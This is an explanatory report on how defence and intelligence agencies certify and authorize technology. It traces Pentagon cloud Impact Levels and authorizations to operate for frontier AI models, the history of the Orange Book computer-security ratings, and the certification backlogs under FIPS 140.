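# How defence and intelligence institutions trade capability for trust when they adopt frontier AI

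## What defence and intelligence agencies approve before they use a technology

Armed forces and intelligence agencies run software on their networks only after someone has tested it and a named official has accepted the risk in writing. Because testing takes time and the official often approves a product with some functions switched off, an approved system is usually older and less capable than the best one on sale. Agencies accept this so that they can trust what they run. The gap is easy to see with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, because staff can buy the unrestricted product themselves.

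*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an anonymous US official who pays for a personal subscription to Anthropic's model, Claude. The official said that 20 minutes with it at home produces as much work as four hours on government systems. The Pentagon gives its staff approved AI models through a portal called GenAI.mil, but the official could not connect other software to the portal, use it inside a mailbox, or build agents with it (programs that carry out tasks of several steps on their own). This is one person's estimate, and some staff had more to work with. In July 2026, the portal's task force was teaching sailors at Pearl Harbor to build agents. The complaint is also more about missing connections than old models, but security testing does delay the arrival of new ones. The Pentagon added a version of ChatGPT to the portal in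 August 2026 after months of security tests (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). The certification lag is the time between a product's public release and its approved use inside the institution.

Most of the evidence here is American because the United States has the fullest public record of how approval works. The US government publishes its rulebooks, and a specialist press reports on individual approvals. US civilian, defence and intelligence agencies share one basic procedure, although the intelligence agencies disclose much less about how they apply it.

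### Assurance, certification and authorization to operate

Assurance is evidence that a system does what its maker claims and nothing harmful. It is separate from the system's features. Two messaging programs may both offer encryption, but if an outside laboratory has examined the code of only one, that one has more assurance. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations, defines assurance as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk, within a defined scope. Because assurance is limited to that scope, evidence that a model summarises supply reports well does not carry over to choosing targets.

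Certification is a formal finding that a particular version of a product meets a stated standard. An evaluator signs it, usually one that neither makes nor depends on the product. The Pentagon gets most of its AI through cloud services, for which the nearest equivalent is a provisional authorization. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which sets the Pentagon's security requirements for cloud services, grants it under its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). Each authorization covers only one specific service. Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization*, for example, limits the company's approval for sensitive unclassified data to specific products, and customers must run them in a restricted configuration and buy a higher tier of support.

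An authorization to operate (ATO) is a written acceptance of the risk of running a system on a given network, signed by an authorizing official, a senior manager in the organisation that will use the system. Certification covers only the product, but an ATO covers the product in one place, with that organisation's data and users, so two commands can read the same test report and decide differently. Under DISA's rules for cloud services, DISA's authorizing official signs a provisional authorization, and the user organisation's official must draw on it but still has to accept the risk separately.

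### Classified networks, air gaps and Impact Levels

The Pentagon keeps its data on separate networks according to sensitivity. NIPRNet carries unclassified work and reaches the public internet through gateways that the department controls. SIPRNet carries information up to secret, and more highly classified work has its own networks. An air-gapped network is separated from the public internet, so software and data reach it only by controlled transfer. A supplier cannot update its product on such a network over the internet, so someone has to check each new version, carry it over and install it.

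Impact Levels are the Pentagon's scale of cloud security. The organisation using a service assigns its data a level, which determines the safeguards the supplier must have and which other customers may share the service.

| Level | Data | Who may share the service | How Pentagon staff usually reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public information and unclassified data of low sensitivity | Any customer, including the public | The internet |
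| IL4 | Sensitive unclassified data | US government bodies and companies that work for them | NIPRNet |
| IL5 | Sensitive unclassified data that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | Federal agencies and contractors that run systems for them | NIPRNet |
| IL6 | Classified data up to secret | Federal agencies and contractors that run secret systems for them, on separate infrastructure | SIPRNet |

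DISA's impact levels skip 1 and 3 because an earlier edition merged them into neighbouring levels, according to FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide*. At IL6, the supplier must dedicate the whole infrastructure to government use, although DISA expects it to be an exact or close copy of the commercial service. The versions of ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini on GenAI.mil have IL5 approval, according to Vincent (2026), *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*.

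Officials and companies also speak of "IL7". Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI on its classified* (2026) calls it a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. DISA's guide covers classifications only up to secret and leaves anything higher to other Pentagon policies. An older edition had a section on levels beyond 6, which DISA deleted "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy", according to the *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History*. Outsiders can therefore look up what IL5 requires, but they have no public standard for judging a claim of IL7 approval.

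### One system through the steps

Suppose an Army logistics command wants a commercial AI service to summarise sensitive but unclassified supply reports. The general procedure comes from the 2018 *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards body. It has seven steps: prepare, categorize, select, implement, assess, authorize and monitor. DISA's guide adds the details for cloud services.

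The command first assesses how much harm would follow if the information were leaked, altered or made unavailable. This assessment determines the Impact Level, here IL4 or IL5, which sets the required safeguards, known as controls. Examples include encrypting stored files, logging who opened them and screening the supplier's staff. At these levels, some part of the Pentagon must also sponsor the service, so a company with no military customer yet has no ordinary route to approval.

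Next, an accredited outside assessor tests whether the supplier has put the controls in place correctly and whether they work as intended. DISA's assessors then review the resulting report and write a judgement of the overall risk, and DISA's official decides on the provisional authorization. If the AI company runs its service on another company's cloud, it inherits that cloud's safeguards but still needs its own authorization, which it may lose if the underlying cloud loses its approval. In October 2026 the Army opened Project Gatekeeper, which lets a vendor run its code through the Army's automated security checks before any contract exists. Mitchell (2026), in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*, reports the Army's software architect David Wright as saying that the idea is to give vendors quicker feedback, "not to lessen the security requirements".

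The command then assembles an authorization package. It contains a summary, the security and privacy plans, the assessors' reports, and a "plan of action and milestones", which sets out how the owner will correct the faults the assessors found. Owners rank those faults by seriousness and may leave some uncorrected if they give a reason. An authorized system can therefore have known defects, and the package exists so that the official knows about them before signing.

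The command's authorizing official reads the package and either signs an authorization to operate (ATO) or refuses. An ATO runs for a specified period and can require extra logging or limit the number of users, the hours of use, or the functions available. Many of the restrictions that staff complain about are conditions of the ATO. An Army official's ATO permits use only within the Army, so the Navy needs its own to use the same service unless the Pentagon has issued a department-wide authorization.

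The command then tracks changes to the software and its surroundings, reassesses the controls and reports to the official, who can bring the end date forward at any time. Renewal may come on schedule, or after an event that raises the risk above what the official accepted. After such an event, the official chooses between a review limited to the event and a complete new review.

In practice, many organisations have treated the signed approval as the end of the process. In GovCIO Media & Research's *New DOW Cyber Construct Aims for 'Machine-Speed' Defense*, Shery Thomas, an IT officer at Navy Installations Command, says the biggest hurdle is getting people to stop thinking in terms of a three-year approval. In September 2025 the Department of War (2025), a name the Pentagon has also used since that year, announced a replacement for the NIST procedure. It criticised the old framework for static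 checklists and "snapshot in time" assessments, and promised continuous automated monitoring.

The change is smaller on paper than the announcement suggests. DOD CIO's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct* maps the old steps onto five new phases. The design phase covers preparing, categorizing and selecting, and the build, test, onboard and operations phases correspond to the remaining four steps. The construct's additions are mostly at the end, where live data from each system goes to a watch officer who can disconnect that system. The process still includes an authorization to operate. More than a year after the announcement, Mitchell still said that getting one was typically a manual process and often took months.

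### What a frontier model changes for the approving official

Programmers write the rules of ordinary software, so the same input normally gives the same output, and a tester who finds a fault can trace it to particular lines of code. A frontier model learns its behaviour from very large amounts of data, and nobody, including its developer, has a written list of the rules it follows. As a result, according to Kapusta and colleagues, no formal theory guarantees what such a model will do, small changes in the input can produce large changes in the output, and testers cannot check every condition. Most chat models also choose their words with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers on different runs, and a correct answer in a test is only one sample of what the model may produce.

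The product also changes faster than ordinary office or military software. Developers release new versions every few months, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September 2026 that the leading company changes every month, "maybe every week". Approval covers what the assessors examined, so when a new version appears, the official can have it reviewed or keep staff on the old one. A review that takes months may end after the next version is out.

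NIST sees no need for a different procedure for any of this. It describes its framework as "technology neutral" because the steps stay the same for any information system, and only the controls and the ways of assessing them vary. Kapusta and colleagues agree that the existing reviews should stay, but they warn that reviews built around predictable software can prove insufficient. In their example, a security team tests a robot's software for familiar weaknesses but never tries images designed to mislead its AI model, while a safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable. The robot passes both reviews, but it can still make a dangerous movement when somebody shows it such an image.

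The proposed remedy is an assurance case, a structured argument that supports an explicit claim about the system with evidence from every review. The case stays open after fielding, and the owner reassesses the system at regular intervals and after major changes. The proposal leaves each programme to set its own required level of performance or risk, so two systems that have completed the process may have met quite different standards.

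### Secrecy, behaviour and supply

An official who approves a frontier model is trusting that secrets entered into it will not leak, that it will behave as intended, and that its supplier will keep providing it on acceptable terms. Evidence about one of these is of little use in judging the others.

Most approval requirements concern secrecy. Impact Levels, separate infrastructure, staff screening and air gaps exist mainly to keep data from people who should not see it, and assessors have long experience of checking them. A model on a fully isolated network can still invent a fact or misread an order, and assessors are much less able to establish whether a model will give sound advice than whether a disk is encrypted.

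Trust in a model's behaviour depends on testing the model and monitoring it in use. A provisional authorization adds little to this trust because it is based on a security assessment of the service that hosts the model.

Supply depends on contracts, ownership and politics. DISA's guide requires that officials and users get six months' notice of a possible change in a cloud supplier's ownership, so that users have time to retrieve their data and leave. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic in 2026 was over contract terms, not ownership. Claude was already running on classified networks when the company insisted on terms barring its use for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes. It declared the company a supply-chain risk and began removing its products, and Anthropic sued. Michael later said the department had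 been wrong to rely on a single model, whichever company made it. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies to put their AI on classified networks. Having more suppliers makes losing one less disruptive, but it gives officials more services to assess and more risks to formally accept.

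## The Orange Book: how the Pentagon tried to certify commercial computers, 1967 to 1999

In the 1980s the Pentagon tried to certify commercial operating systems so that armed forces and intelligence agencies could buy ordinary computers and trust them with secrets. Its rulebook was the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book for the colour of its cover. The scheme ran from 1983 until an international standard replaced it in 1999. Two people who worked on it have written detailed accounts, and they disagree about its worth. Lipner, who wrote *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, was an engineer who reviewed the rulebook before publication and later managed a computer maker's attempt to earn its highest rating. Schaefer, who wrote *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, was chief scientist of the government centre that awarded the ratings.

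### Multilevel security and the Ware Report

Until the 1960s, agencies protected their computers by keeping them in locked rooms that only vetted staff could enter. Each machine ran one job at a time. Time-sharing then let many people use one machine at once from separate terminals, with all their programs and data in its memory together. An agency whose users held different clearances had to buy separate machines, clear everyone for everything, or find one computer that could safely serve them all while holding data of several classifications. This last option is called multilevel security.

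The Air Force had practical reasons for wanting it. Its Military Airlift Command ran a mostly unclassified cargo and passenger service but sometimes had to classify missions that used the same aircraft and crews. By 1970 it wanted to plan the classified missions on mainframes that people without clearances also used. An Air Force computer centre in the Pentagon had a milder version of the problem. It wanted programmers with secret clearances to write models that analysts would run on top secret data.

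In 1967 Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's classified communications, told a conference that designers must treat every program as hostile and that an appropriate authority must approve the software in control of the machine (MacKenzie and Pottinger, *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, 1997). He expected a properly designed system to cost perhaps 10 percent more than a minimally acceptable one. The same year, a defence contractor proposed selling outsiders time on a mainframe that it used for a classified aircraft project, and the Pentagon discovered that it had no policy for this. That October the Pentagon set up a task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation.

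The Ware Report of February 1970 concluded that the technology of the day could not provide a secure open system, meaning one that held classified information while serving some users with no clearance. The task force also expected little from commercial products, because their makers had not designed them with security controls. Operating systems were already too large for anyone to test under every condition. The report also covered how officials should approve systems for use. Lipner finds these proposals not radically different from the Pentagon rules of 2014, so the authorization to operate has roots in the report.

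### The reference monitor

The Air Force still needed multilevel computers. Major Roger Schell, who ran much of its security research, thought Ware's group had listed the problems and offered almost no solutions, so he commissioned another study. The panel, led by the consultant James Anderson, reported in October 1972. It found that teams hired to break into existing systems had succeeded every time, and that patching the holes they found was expensive and probably futile. It estimated that the lack of multilevel computers was costing the Air Force $100 million a year, and it proposed an $8 million research programme.

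The Anderson Report's central idea was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data against a list of what that program and its user may do. Schaefer quotes the three properties it must have:

- It must be tamper-proof, since anyone who can alter the mechanism can switch off the protection.
- It must always be invoked, so that no program can reach data by another route.
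- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The last property makes certification possible. The panel argued that evaluators have no basis for certifying a system unless they can establish that the mechanism works in every case.

Schell proposed to build the reference monitor as a security kernel, a small core beneath the rest of the operating system. Programs outside the kernel would have to request access through it, so evaluators could ignore everything else, even code that an enemy had written. This offered a way to avoid trading capability for trust, because an agency could run large, modern, untrusted software and concentrate its scrutiny on a small part. An early demonstration kernel had about 20 subroutines and 1,000 instructions. Later kernels were much larger, and the one that Digital Equipment Corporation wrote in the 1980s had almost 50,000 executable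 statements. The drafters of the Orange Book eventually replaced the requirement that the mechanism be "small enough" with one that it be simple enough in its organisation.

Evaluators also needed an exact definition of security to check the kernel against. The Pentagon adopted one by David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the research organisation MITRE. It gives every user and running program a clearance, and every file a classification, on the same scale. Under the "no read up" rule, a program may read a file only if its clearance is at least as high as the file's classification. Under the "no write down" rule, a program that is reading one file may write to another only if the second file's classification is at least as high as the first's.

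The second rule guards against a Trojan horse, a program that does something useful while secretly doing something else. Suppose an officer with a secret clearance runs a text editor that an enemy has altered. The editor needs to read the officer's secret files, but without the rule it could also copy them into an unclassified file for anyone to collect. The rule makes the computer block the copy without anyone having to inspect the editor.

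Bell and LaPadula also proved that a system that starts in a secure state, as they defined it, stays secure if every change obeys the rules, so a designer needs to check only the individual changes. The proof is useful only if their definition of security is adequate. In 1985 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory described an imaginary "System Z" that answers any request by lowering every user and file to the lowest classification. He argued that it satisfies the theorem while protecting nothing, although specialists dispute whether this refutes the model.

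### From building secure systems to rating commercial ones

At first the Pentagon paid for secure systems directly. Schell's largest effort, Project Guardian, would have rebuilt Multics, a time-sharing system sold by Honeywell, around a security kernel. Some senior Air Force officials believed industry would solve any problem worth solving. The Air Force never fully funded the project, and it collapsed in 1976. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, then supported at least four more secure operating systems, nearly all at research contractors that did not sell computers to the public.

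By the end of the decade the government had concluded that neither route would work. Ware (1997) recalls in *New vistas on info-system security* that industry was not producing secure software because it saw no commercial demand, and the government thought it could not afford all the development itself. Systems built specially for the military also became hard to maintain, because manufacturers discontinued the hardware, the developers moved on, and soon few people understood the software.

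Stephen Walker, a Pentagon official who had managed ARPA's security research, promoted a different arrangement, which government and industry adopted in late 1980. Companies would develop secure operating systems at their own expense and could recover their costs only through sales. The government would evaluate the systems free of charge, and agencies could buy any that passed without further qualification. The Pentagon would get commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) products, built for the general market and maintained by their makers, with an official judgement of how far to trust each one.

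Walker wanted to put the evaluators in a civilian standards agency, because the NSA was used to telling contractors exactly what to build and keeping the work secret. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, pounded his desk and threatened to go to the President. They compromised on a separate centre inside the NSA, which opened in 1981 with Schell as its deputy director.

### What the classes required

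The centre circulated a first draft in May 1982 and published the Orange Book in August 1983. It became a Defense Department standard in December 1985. The book defined seven classes, from D, for products that had failed to qualify for a higher class, up to A1. Each class included the requirements of the one below. The 1982 draft also named an existing or planned system as an example of each class. The last column of the table totals the evaluations Lipner lists for 1984 to 1998, including repeat evaluations of new versions and a few database and network products.

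| Class | What it added | Example in 1982 | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing | Products without a higher rating | – |
| C1 | Users log in, and owners of files decide who may open them | Unix | 1 |
| C2 | The system holds each individual accountable, logs security events, and clears storage before reusing it | IBM's RACF and rival add-ons for IBM mainframes | 32 |
| B1 | Files carry classification labels, and the system enforces the Bell–LaPadula rules on them | Honeywell's GCOS, with security added later | 28 |
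| B2 | The rules cover everything users can reach, the maker looks for hidden leaks, and the design is orderly enough to examine | Multics | 6 |
| B3 | A minimal core meets the reference monitor's requirements | The Multics that Project Guardian would have produced | 5 |
| A1 | No new functions, but a mathematical proof that the design obeys the security model | Honeywell's SCOMP and three other kernel-based systems | 4 |

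The important boundary is between C2 and B1. In the C classes access is discretionary, so a user who can open a file can pass its contents to anyone. From B1 upwards the computer enforces the classification rules through mandatory controls, which users cannot override. A maker could add these controls to an existing product to reach B1, but for B2 and above it usually had to design for security from the start. These higher classes were the ones the centre cared about. Its staff called B1 "mandatory access control training wheels" and assumed that companies would soon move beyond it.

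Each class bundled features with assurance, so a company could not earn credit for building a simple product with unusual care. Some of the drafters had wanted to let makers choose requirements to suit a product's purpose. Schell argued that procurement officers know how to specify purchases but cannot compare rival security designs, so they needed a short scale on which a higher rating always meant a safer product. The others accepted his argument.

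Even the A1 proof showed only that the design agreed with the security model, not that the code matched the design. Robert Boyer and J. Strother Moore, specialists in automated proof, called this a "travesty of mathematical proof". Peter Neumann, who had led early work of this kind at the research institute SRI, defended it on practical grounds. He told MacKenzie and Pottinger that proving the code is pointless if the design is wrong, and that by the time anyone finishes proving the whole system, the vendor has released three or four newer versions.

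### One evaluation from start to finish

According to the National Research Council's *Criteria to Evaluate Computer and Network Security* (1991), an evaluation began with a proposal in which the company stated its goals and basic technical approach. The centre then worked out how many staff it would need. In the vendor assistance phase that followed, evaluators monitored the work and commented on it, but deliberately avoided giving advice. Officials worried about the legal consequences of appearing to direct a company that was not under contract. Schaefer says the centre had meant its evaluators to show companies ways around design problems, but that they rarely did. Many evaluators were recent graduates, and developers complained that they knew less than the people whose work they were judging.

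In the next stage, design analysis, the evaluators studied the product in depth and decided whether it met each requirement. The wording of the Orange Book began to cause trouble at this point. Class C2, for example, required control over access to "named objects (e.g. files and programs)". Operating systems also have channels through which running programs pass messages to one another. If such a channel counted as a named object, the company had to add access checks and logging to it. The drafters had worked together since the 1970s and thought the phrase was clear, but when the people now applying it asked what particular terms meant, the drafters often disagreed.

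The centre therefore issued formal interpretations, which evaluators treated like case law. Each took weeks to years of proposal, comment and revision, and according to Schaefer they always seemed to add requirements, which became known as "criteria creep". Companies often had to choose a design before the ruling came, and a wrong choice was very expensive to correct. Some gave up because their hardware became obsolete while they waited. Evaluators and vendors argued these questions on a shared electronic forum that collected more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000. One entry from 1988 defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

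Documentation grew in the same way. For C2 and B1 the Orange Book required a user's guide, an administrator's manual, records of tests and a short account of the design. By the mid-1980s evaluators were insisting on detailed design documents even at these levels, because they could not otherwise understand the product well enough to judge it. This was reasonable, since companies' own documents were often incomplete or out of date. But the companies responded by hiring staff and contractors to write documents for the evaluators, while the developers did not use these documents in their work. The documents therefore became much better evidence of a company's willingness to produce them than of how it built the product.

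In the formal evaluation phase, the centre tested the finished product and tried to break into it. A product that passed went onto the Evaluated Products List, from which agencies could buy. By then there was already a certification lag, with the listed version usually several maintenance releases behind the one on sale. The centre later let makers of products in the lower classes update them without a full re-evaluation. During Schaefer's time it could not agree on how to do this at B2 or above, so the systems with the strongest assurance were the hardest to keep current.

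Even insiders could misjudge how a product would be rated. The 1982 draft had named IBM's RACF, an add-on that controls who may open which files on an IBM mainframe, as an example of C2, but in 1984 the centre rated it C1. Lipner remembers people at the time attributing this to IBM's refusal to clear storage before reuse, which its engineers thought would slow the machine too much. Schaefer says the reason was that customers could turn off the security log to gain speed. On either account, IBM missed C2 because it kept performance that its customers wanted. A competing product, ACF2, did clear its storage and earned C2 at about the same time. RACF was the only product ever to receive C1.

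The centre had dropped the examples from later drafts, so evaluators had no agreed example of each class to compare products with. Several of the original examples would have failed. KVM, a kernel-based system listed under A1 in the draft, ran many separate virtual computers on one machine. Its kernel could not identify which person was doing what inside each of them, so it missed a basic requirement of individual accountability. Under the rules it would have received a D, the same rating as products with no protection at all, even though its design met the A1 standards for structure and proof.

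### Digital's cancelled system and the small market

The centre had expected companies to work their way up to higher ratings. Lipner reports that by 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics (B2) and Honeywell's SCOMP (A1), had earned B2 or above. A secure network product had also reached B2. Three products had B1 ratings, and the centre had completed 12 evaluations at C2.

Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the largest computer makers, began planning a security kernel for its VAX computers in 1981 and had a prototype running by 1984. The developers kept their machine in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory, disconnected from the company's network, so that nobody could plant hidden code in it. Customers started full field tests in late 1989, and the engineers were confident of an A1 rating. Digital cancelled the product in 1990. Lipner, the manager responsible,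 told MacKenzie and Pottinger that the market was too small and that cancelling was better than selling at a loss.

Several things had shrunk that market during the nine years of work. The VAX model Digital had designed the kernel for was near the end of its life and slow for its price. To save time, the team had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way of connecting computers in a building, and test customers objected. Many buyers had moved from shared machines to individual workstations, which made a secure time-sharing system less useful. US export controls on B3 and A1 systems would have obstructed sales even to close NATO allies. Digital could have fixed the technical shortcomings, but it did not believe sales would repay the cost.

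Other companies reached similar conclusions. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP and never broke even. Its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating for a planned successor would enlarge the market by at most 5 percent over B3, so Honeywell dropped the proof. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system for personal computers and then gave it to a security consultancy that Walker had founded.

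MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle in which designing for a high class and waiting for the evaluation made a product expensive and, by the time it went on sale, outdated. Buyers then chose cheaper, newer products with a lower rating or none. With fewer sales to cover development costs, each secure system became more expensive, and fewer companies tried to build one.

Government buyers did much to keep this going. The National Academies' *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well* found that agencies which nominally required rated products tended to buy whatever was available, useful and compatible with what they had. Its committee collected 30 federal requests for proposals from 1989, ten of them from the Pentagon. Five of the Pentagon's ten cited the government's security standards, but three of those five named no Orange Book class. The sample is small, but it matches other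 evidence. Before the centre had finished writing the rules for evaluating databases, the Air Force adopted a Sybase database, built to the B1 requirements, for its airlift-tracking system.

Procurement law could also stop buyers from requiring a particular rating. When Multics was the only B2 operating system on the list, a procurement officer refused to let the Air Force ask for B2, arguing that a requirement only one product could meet was anticompetitive. Other buyers asked for A1 when all their users held the same high clearance and a B1 product would have been enough. Schaefer adds that the centre could not persuade its own director, or most of its office chiefs, to use any commercial product on its list.

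The Orange Book assumed that commercial customers would make up the difference, but businesses do not sort their staff into secret and top secret. Banks worried mainly that someone might alter a record, while the Bell–LaPadula rules are about who may read it. By 1990 it was clear that companies would not use mandatory controls. The only reliable customers for the upper classes were therefore the parts of government that handled classified data and wanted several classification levels on one machine. They were too few to change how manufacturers designed products for everyone else. The free evaluation did not help much, because it removed a small part of the cost and did not increase sales.

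### "C2 by '92"

In July 1987 a government committee on national security systems directed federal agencies and their contractors to meet a new target of C2 protection by 1992 on multiuser computers that held classified or sensitive unclassified information. The centre promoted the policy under the slogan "C2 by '92".

The policy scaled back the Pentagon's demands to what manufacturers already sold. C2 required individual logins, owners' control over their files, and a security log, which most companies could provide by adjusting their standard operating systems. Since 1967 the purpose of the effort had been to let a computer safely hold secret files while serving users who had no clearance. A C2 computer could not do this because it did not enforce classifications.

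The requirement succeeded in getting products rated. The centre had completed about 20 evaluations in the seven years to 1990, and it completed another 56 by 1998, with a peak of 17 in 1994. Most large companies had their ordinary operating systems evaluated at C2, and it became hard for an agency to buy one that had not been evaluated. Supply met demand because the requirement had moved to a level that ordinary commercial products could meet.

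The ratings covered less than buyers may have supposed. In 1991 the National Research Council noted that none of the rated computers included network software in the evaluated version, although many were going to be connected to networks. Connecting one formally voided its evaluation and added unexamined code that affected security. In 1996 Microsoft's Windows NT held a C2 rating that applied only to stand-alone machines with their floppy disk drives disabled, so an agency that networked its machines or used the drives was not running the configuration that the centre had rated.

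The centre also had a technical reason to lower its ambitions, because systems that followed the security model were hard to use. The Naval Research Laboratory's Military Message Experiment tested a message system built on the Bell–LaPadula rules. According to Lipner, it showed that such a system was almost unusable, and difficult to use securely, when people had to handle email of several classifications. ADEPT-50, an earlier secure system in the Pentagon, had a similar problem. It gave each new file the highest classification of anything the user had opened in that session, and restricted it to people who could see all of those files. As a result, users often wrote files that nobody else could open, and sometimes they could not open the files themselves.

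Designers could relieve this only by making exceptions, without which the system was unusable. A program that sends documents to printers, for example, has to read top secret files and also write to the queue for an unclassified printer, which the rule against writing down forbids. Designers therefore exempted such programs as "trusted" and relied on them to keep the levels apart. Each exemption added code that the mathematical proof did not cover and that evaluators had to check by other means. Lipner thinks the centre's leaders probably had this problem in mind when they turned to C2.

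### The Common Criteria and the argument over the result

The centre evaluated only American companies' products. European governments wrote their own criteria, so a manufacturer that sold on both sides of the Atlantic had to go through two evaluations. In 1999 an international standard, the Common Criteria, replaced both the Orange Book and the European scheme. It abandoned Schell's ladder and let a maker choose its own set of security features and a separate level of assurance, then have a laboratory check the product against both. This suited a wider range of products, but buyers could no longer compare two of them by a single letter and number.

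For some years evaluations went on much as before, with heavy documentation, frequent interpretations, delays and high costs. Independent researchers had begun publishing security holes in commercial products, and evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. The member governments eventually decided that examining design documents in detail brought no benefit, and moved towards narrow lists of features with specified tests. In March 2014 the American body that runs the scheme announced that broad evaluations of general-purpose operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost. It would test only particular functions, in effect rejecting the method that had been the main work of the Orange Book's evaluators.

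Lipner concludes that the scheme failed in its aim, if that aim was a rich supply of highly assured systems with mandatory controls. By 2014 the only remaining product from the upper classes was a descendant of SCOMP. He also says the scheme diverted researchers and companies into formal models, documents and features that customers never used, and he judges that it did more harm than good. He writes that government was not a large enough market to fundamentally change how companies built their products.

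Schaefer accepts most of these facts but draws a different lesson. He argues that companies would not have built trusted systems without a published standard, and that the small set of all-or-nothing classes was the right choice. He blames the execution, citing vague wording, a shortage of experienced evaluators, and an interpretation process so cautious that it drove companies away. In his view, the Common Criteria made things worse by letting makers write their own requirements. His account explains the delays and quarrels well but is less convincing on the missing sales, since Digital gave up a product that it expected to pass, and Honeywell sold fewer than 30 systems despite having the top rating.

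The stronger argument for the scheme is its effect on ordinary products. According to the National Academies, most commercial systems on sale in 1980 had no security features, but by 1990 a significant number let users control access to their files, and many in the field credited government policy. Ware adds that the demand for assurance pushed companies towards better software engineering. The features of C2 are now standard. But RACF and its rivals were on sale before the Orange Book, because businesses wanted to control the many users sharing a mainframe. Lipner leaves open whether manufacturers would have added the same features without the centre. The Orange Book probably hastened changes that commercial customers were ready to pay for, and it had little lasting effect where they were not.

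## How review time becomes a capability gap

Makers kept changing their products while the Orange Book's evaluators examined them, so agencies received versions several releases behind those on sale. Every later approval scheme has had the same problem, because evaluators need a finished version to examine and makers keep working during the review. An agency with a year-old operating system in 1990 went without some speed and a few features. Frontier models improve much faster, so an agency with a year-old model goes without more.

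### Why a certificate ages

A certificate covers one version of a product, so every fix or new feature produces a version that nobody has evaluated. Evaluators have good reason to be strict about this, because a small change in one part of a program can undo the protection in another.

The strictness causes the most difficulty with security fixes. Suppose a laboratory approves an encryption program in March, a researcher publishes a flaw in it in June, and the maker issues a fix within a week. An agency can either install the fix and run an uncertified version, or wait and run a certified version with a publicly known flaw.

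A certificate can also lapse while the product stays the same. FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data. Federal agencies that encrypt sensitive data must use modules that NIST has validated against it. NIST has been replacing version 140-2 with version 140-3. In a conference presentation, Lawlor (2025) told developers that all certificates under the older version would expire on 22 September 2026, and that makers could no longer submit updated modules under it. To stay certified, a maker had to take its module through the newer process, even if its customers were content with the old one.

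Several parts of a frontier model service can become outdated at the same time. The model and the software around it change every few months, and the cloud platform they run on has its own approvals and encryption modules to keep current.

### How long reviews take

*Information Assurance* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the American arm of the Common Criteria, the scheme that had replaced the Orange Book. It found that the programme had benefits but faced considerable challenges. According to Route Fifty's *GAO* (2006), evaluations took so long that agencies often could not find the products they needed on the approved list. In other cases, LinuxSecurity reported, the list had only older versions. GAO also criticised the programme for offering no metrics or evidence that evaluation made products more secure.

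FIPS 140 has a better public record because NIST publishes its queue. A maker pays an accredited laboratory to test the module, and the laboratory sends its report to NIST's validation programme. According to NIST's *Modules In Process List*, after the laboratory pays a fee, the programme assigns the report to a reviewer "as resources become available". The reviewer sends back comments, the laboratory and the maker answer them, and the programme issues the certificate.

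In late September 2025 the programme had 236 modules in process, and laboratories were testing another 243. Lawlor estimated that the programme had about 15 staff. It had issued seven certificates in August and September, and at that rate would have needed more than five years to finish the 236 modules in process.

Reviews sped up afterwards. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, compiled from daily snapshots of the NIST list, tracks a security component for Amazon's cloud servers, and a similar sec-certs record tracks an Intel module. Both products joined the list in mid-2025 and reached the final stage about a year later.

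| Stage | Amazon module | Intel module |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a reviewer | 329 days | 250 days |
| Under review | 25 days | 50 days |
| Questions and answers | 23 days | 41 days |
| Total on the list | 377 days | 341 days |

Amazon's module spent 87 percent of its time waiting for review to begin, and Intel's spent 73 percent. Two modules are a small sample, and the figures exclude the laboratory testing that came first. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* puts the whole process at 18 to 30 months and more than $200,000, with a wait of nearly two years before review begins. The two modules moved faster than that, but by the end of 2025 both had already waited longer than the six months to which the programme had hoped to cut the queue by then.

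The programme has tried to shorten waits in several ways. In February 2024 it announced provisional certificates for modules submitted before that year. According to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*, only 19 modules had by then completed validation under the new version, which the programme had been accepting since 2022. Lawlor judged that the provisional certificates did not shorten waits much. The programme then planned lighter reviews for some modules, such as software at the lowest security level. It is also working with laboratories and makers to automate the checks. That project has a demonstration server and a series of draft reports, according to atsec's *Updates on the ACMVP at ICMC 2026*. The new module that Archer (2026) announced that May, in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, still had to join the queue.

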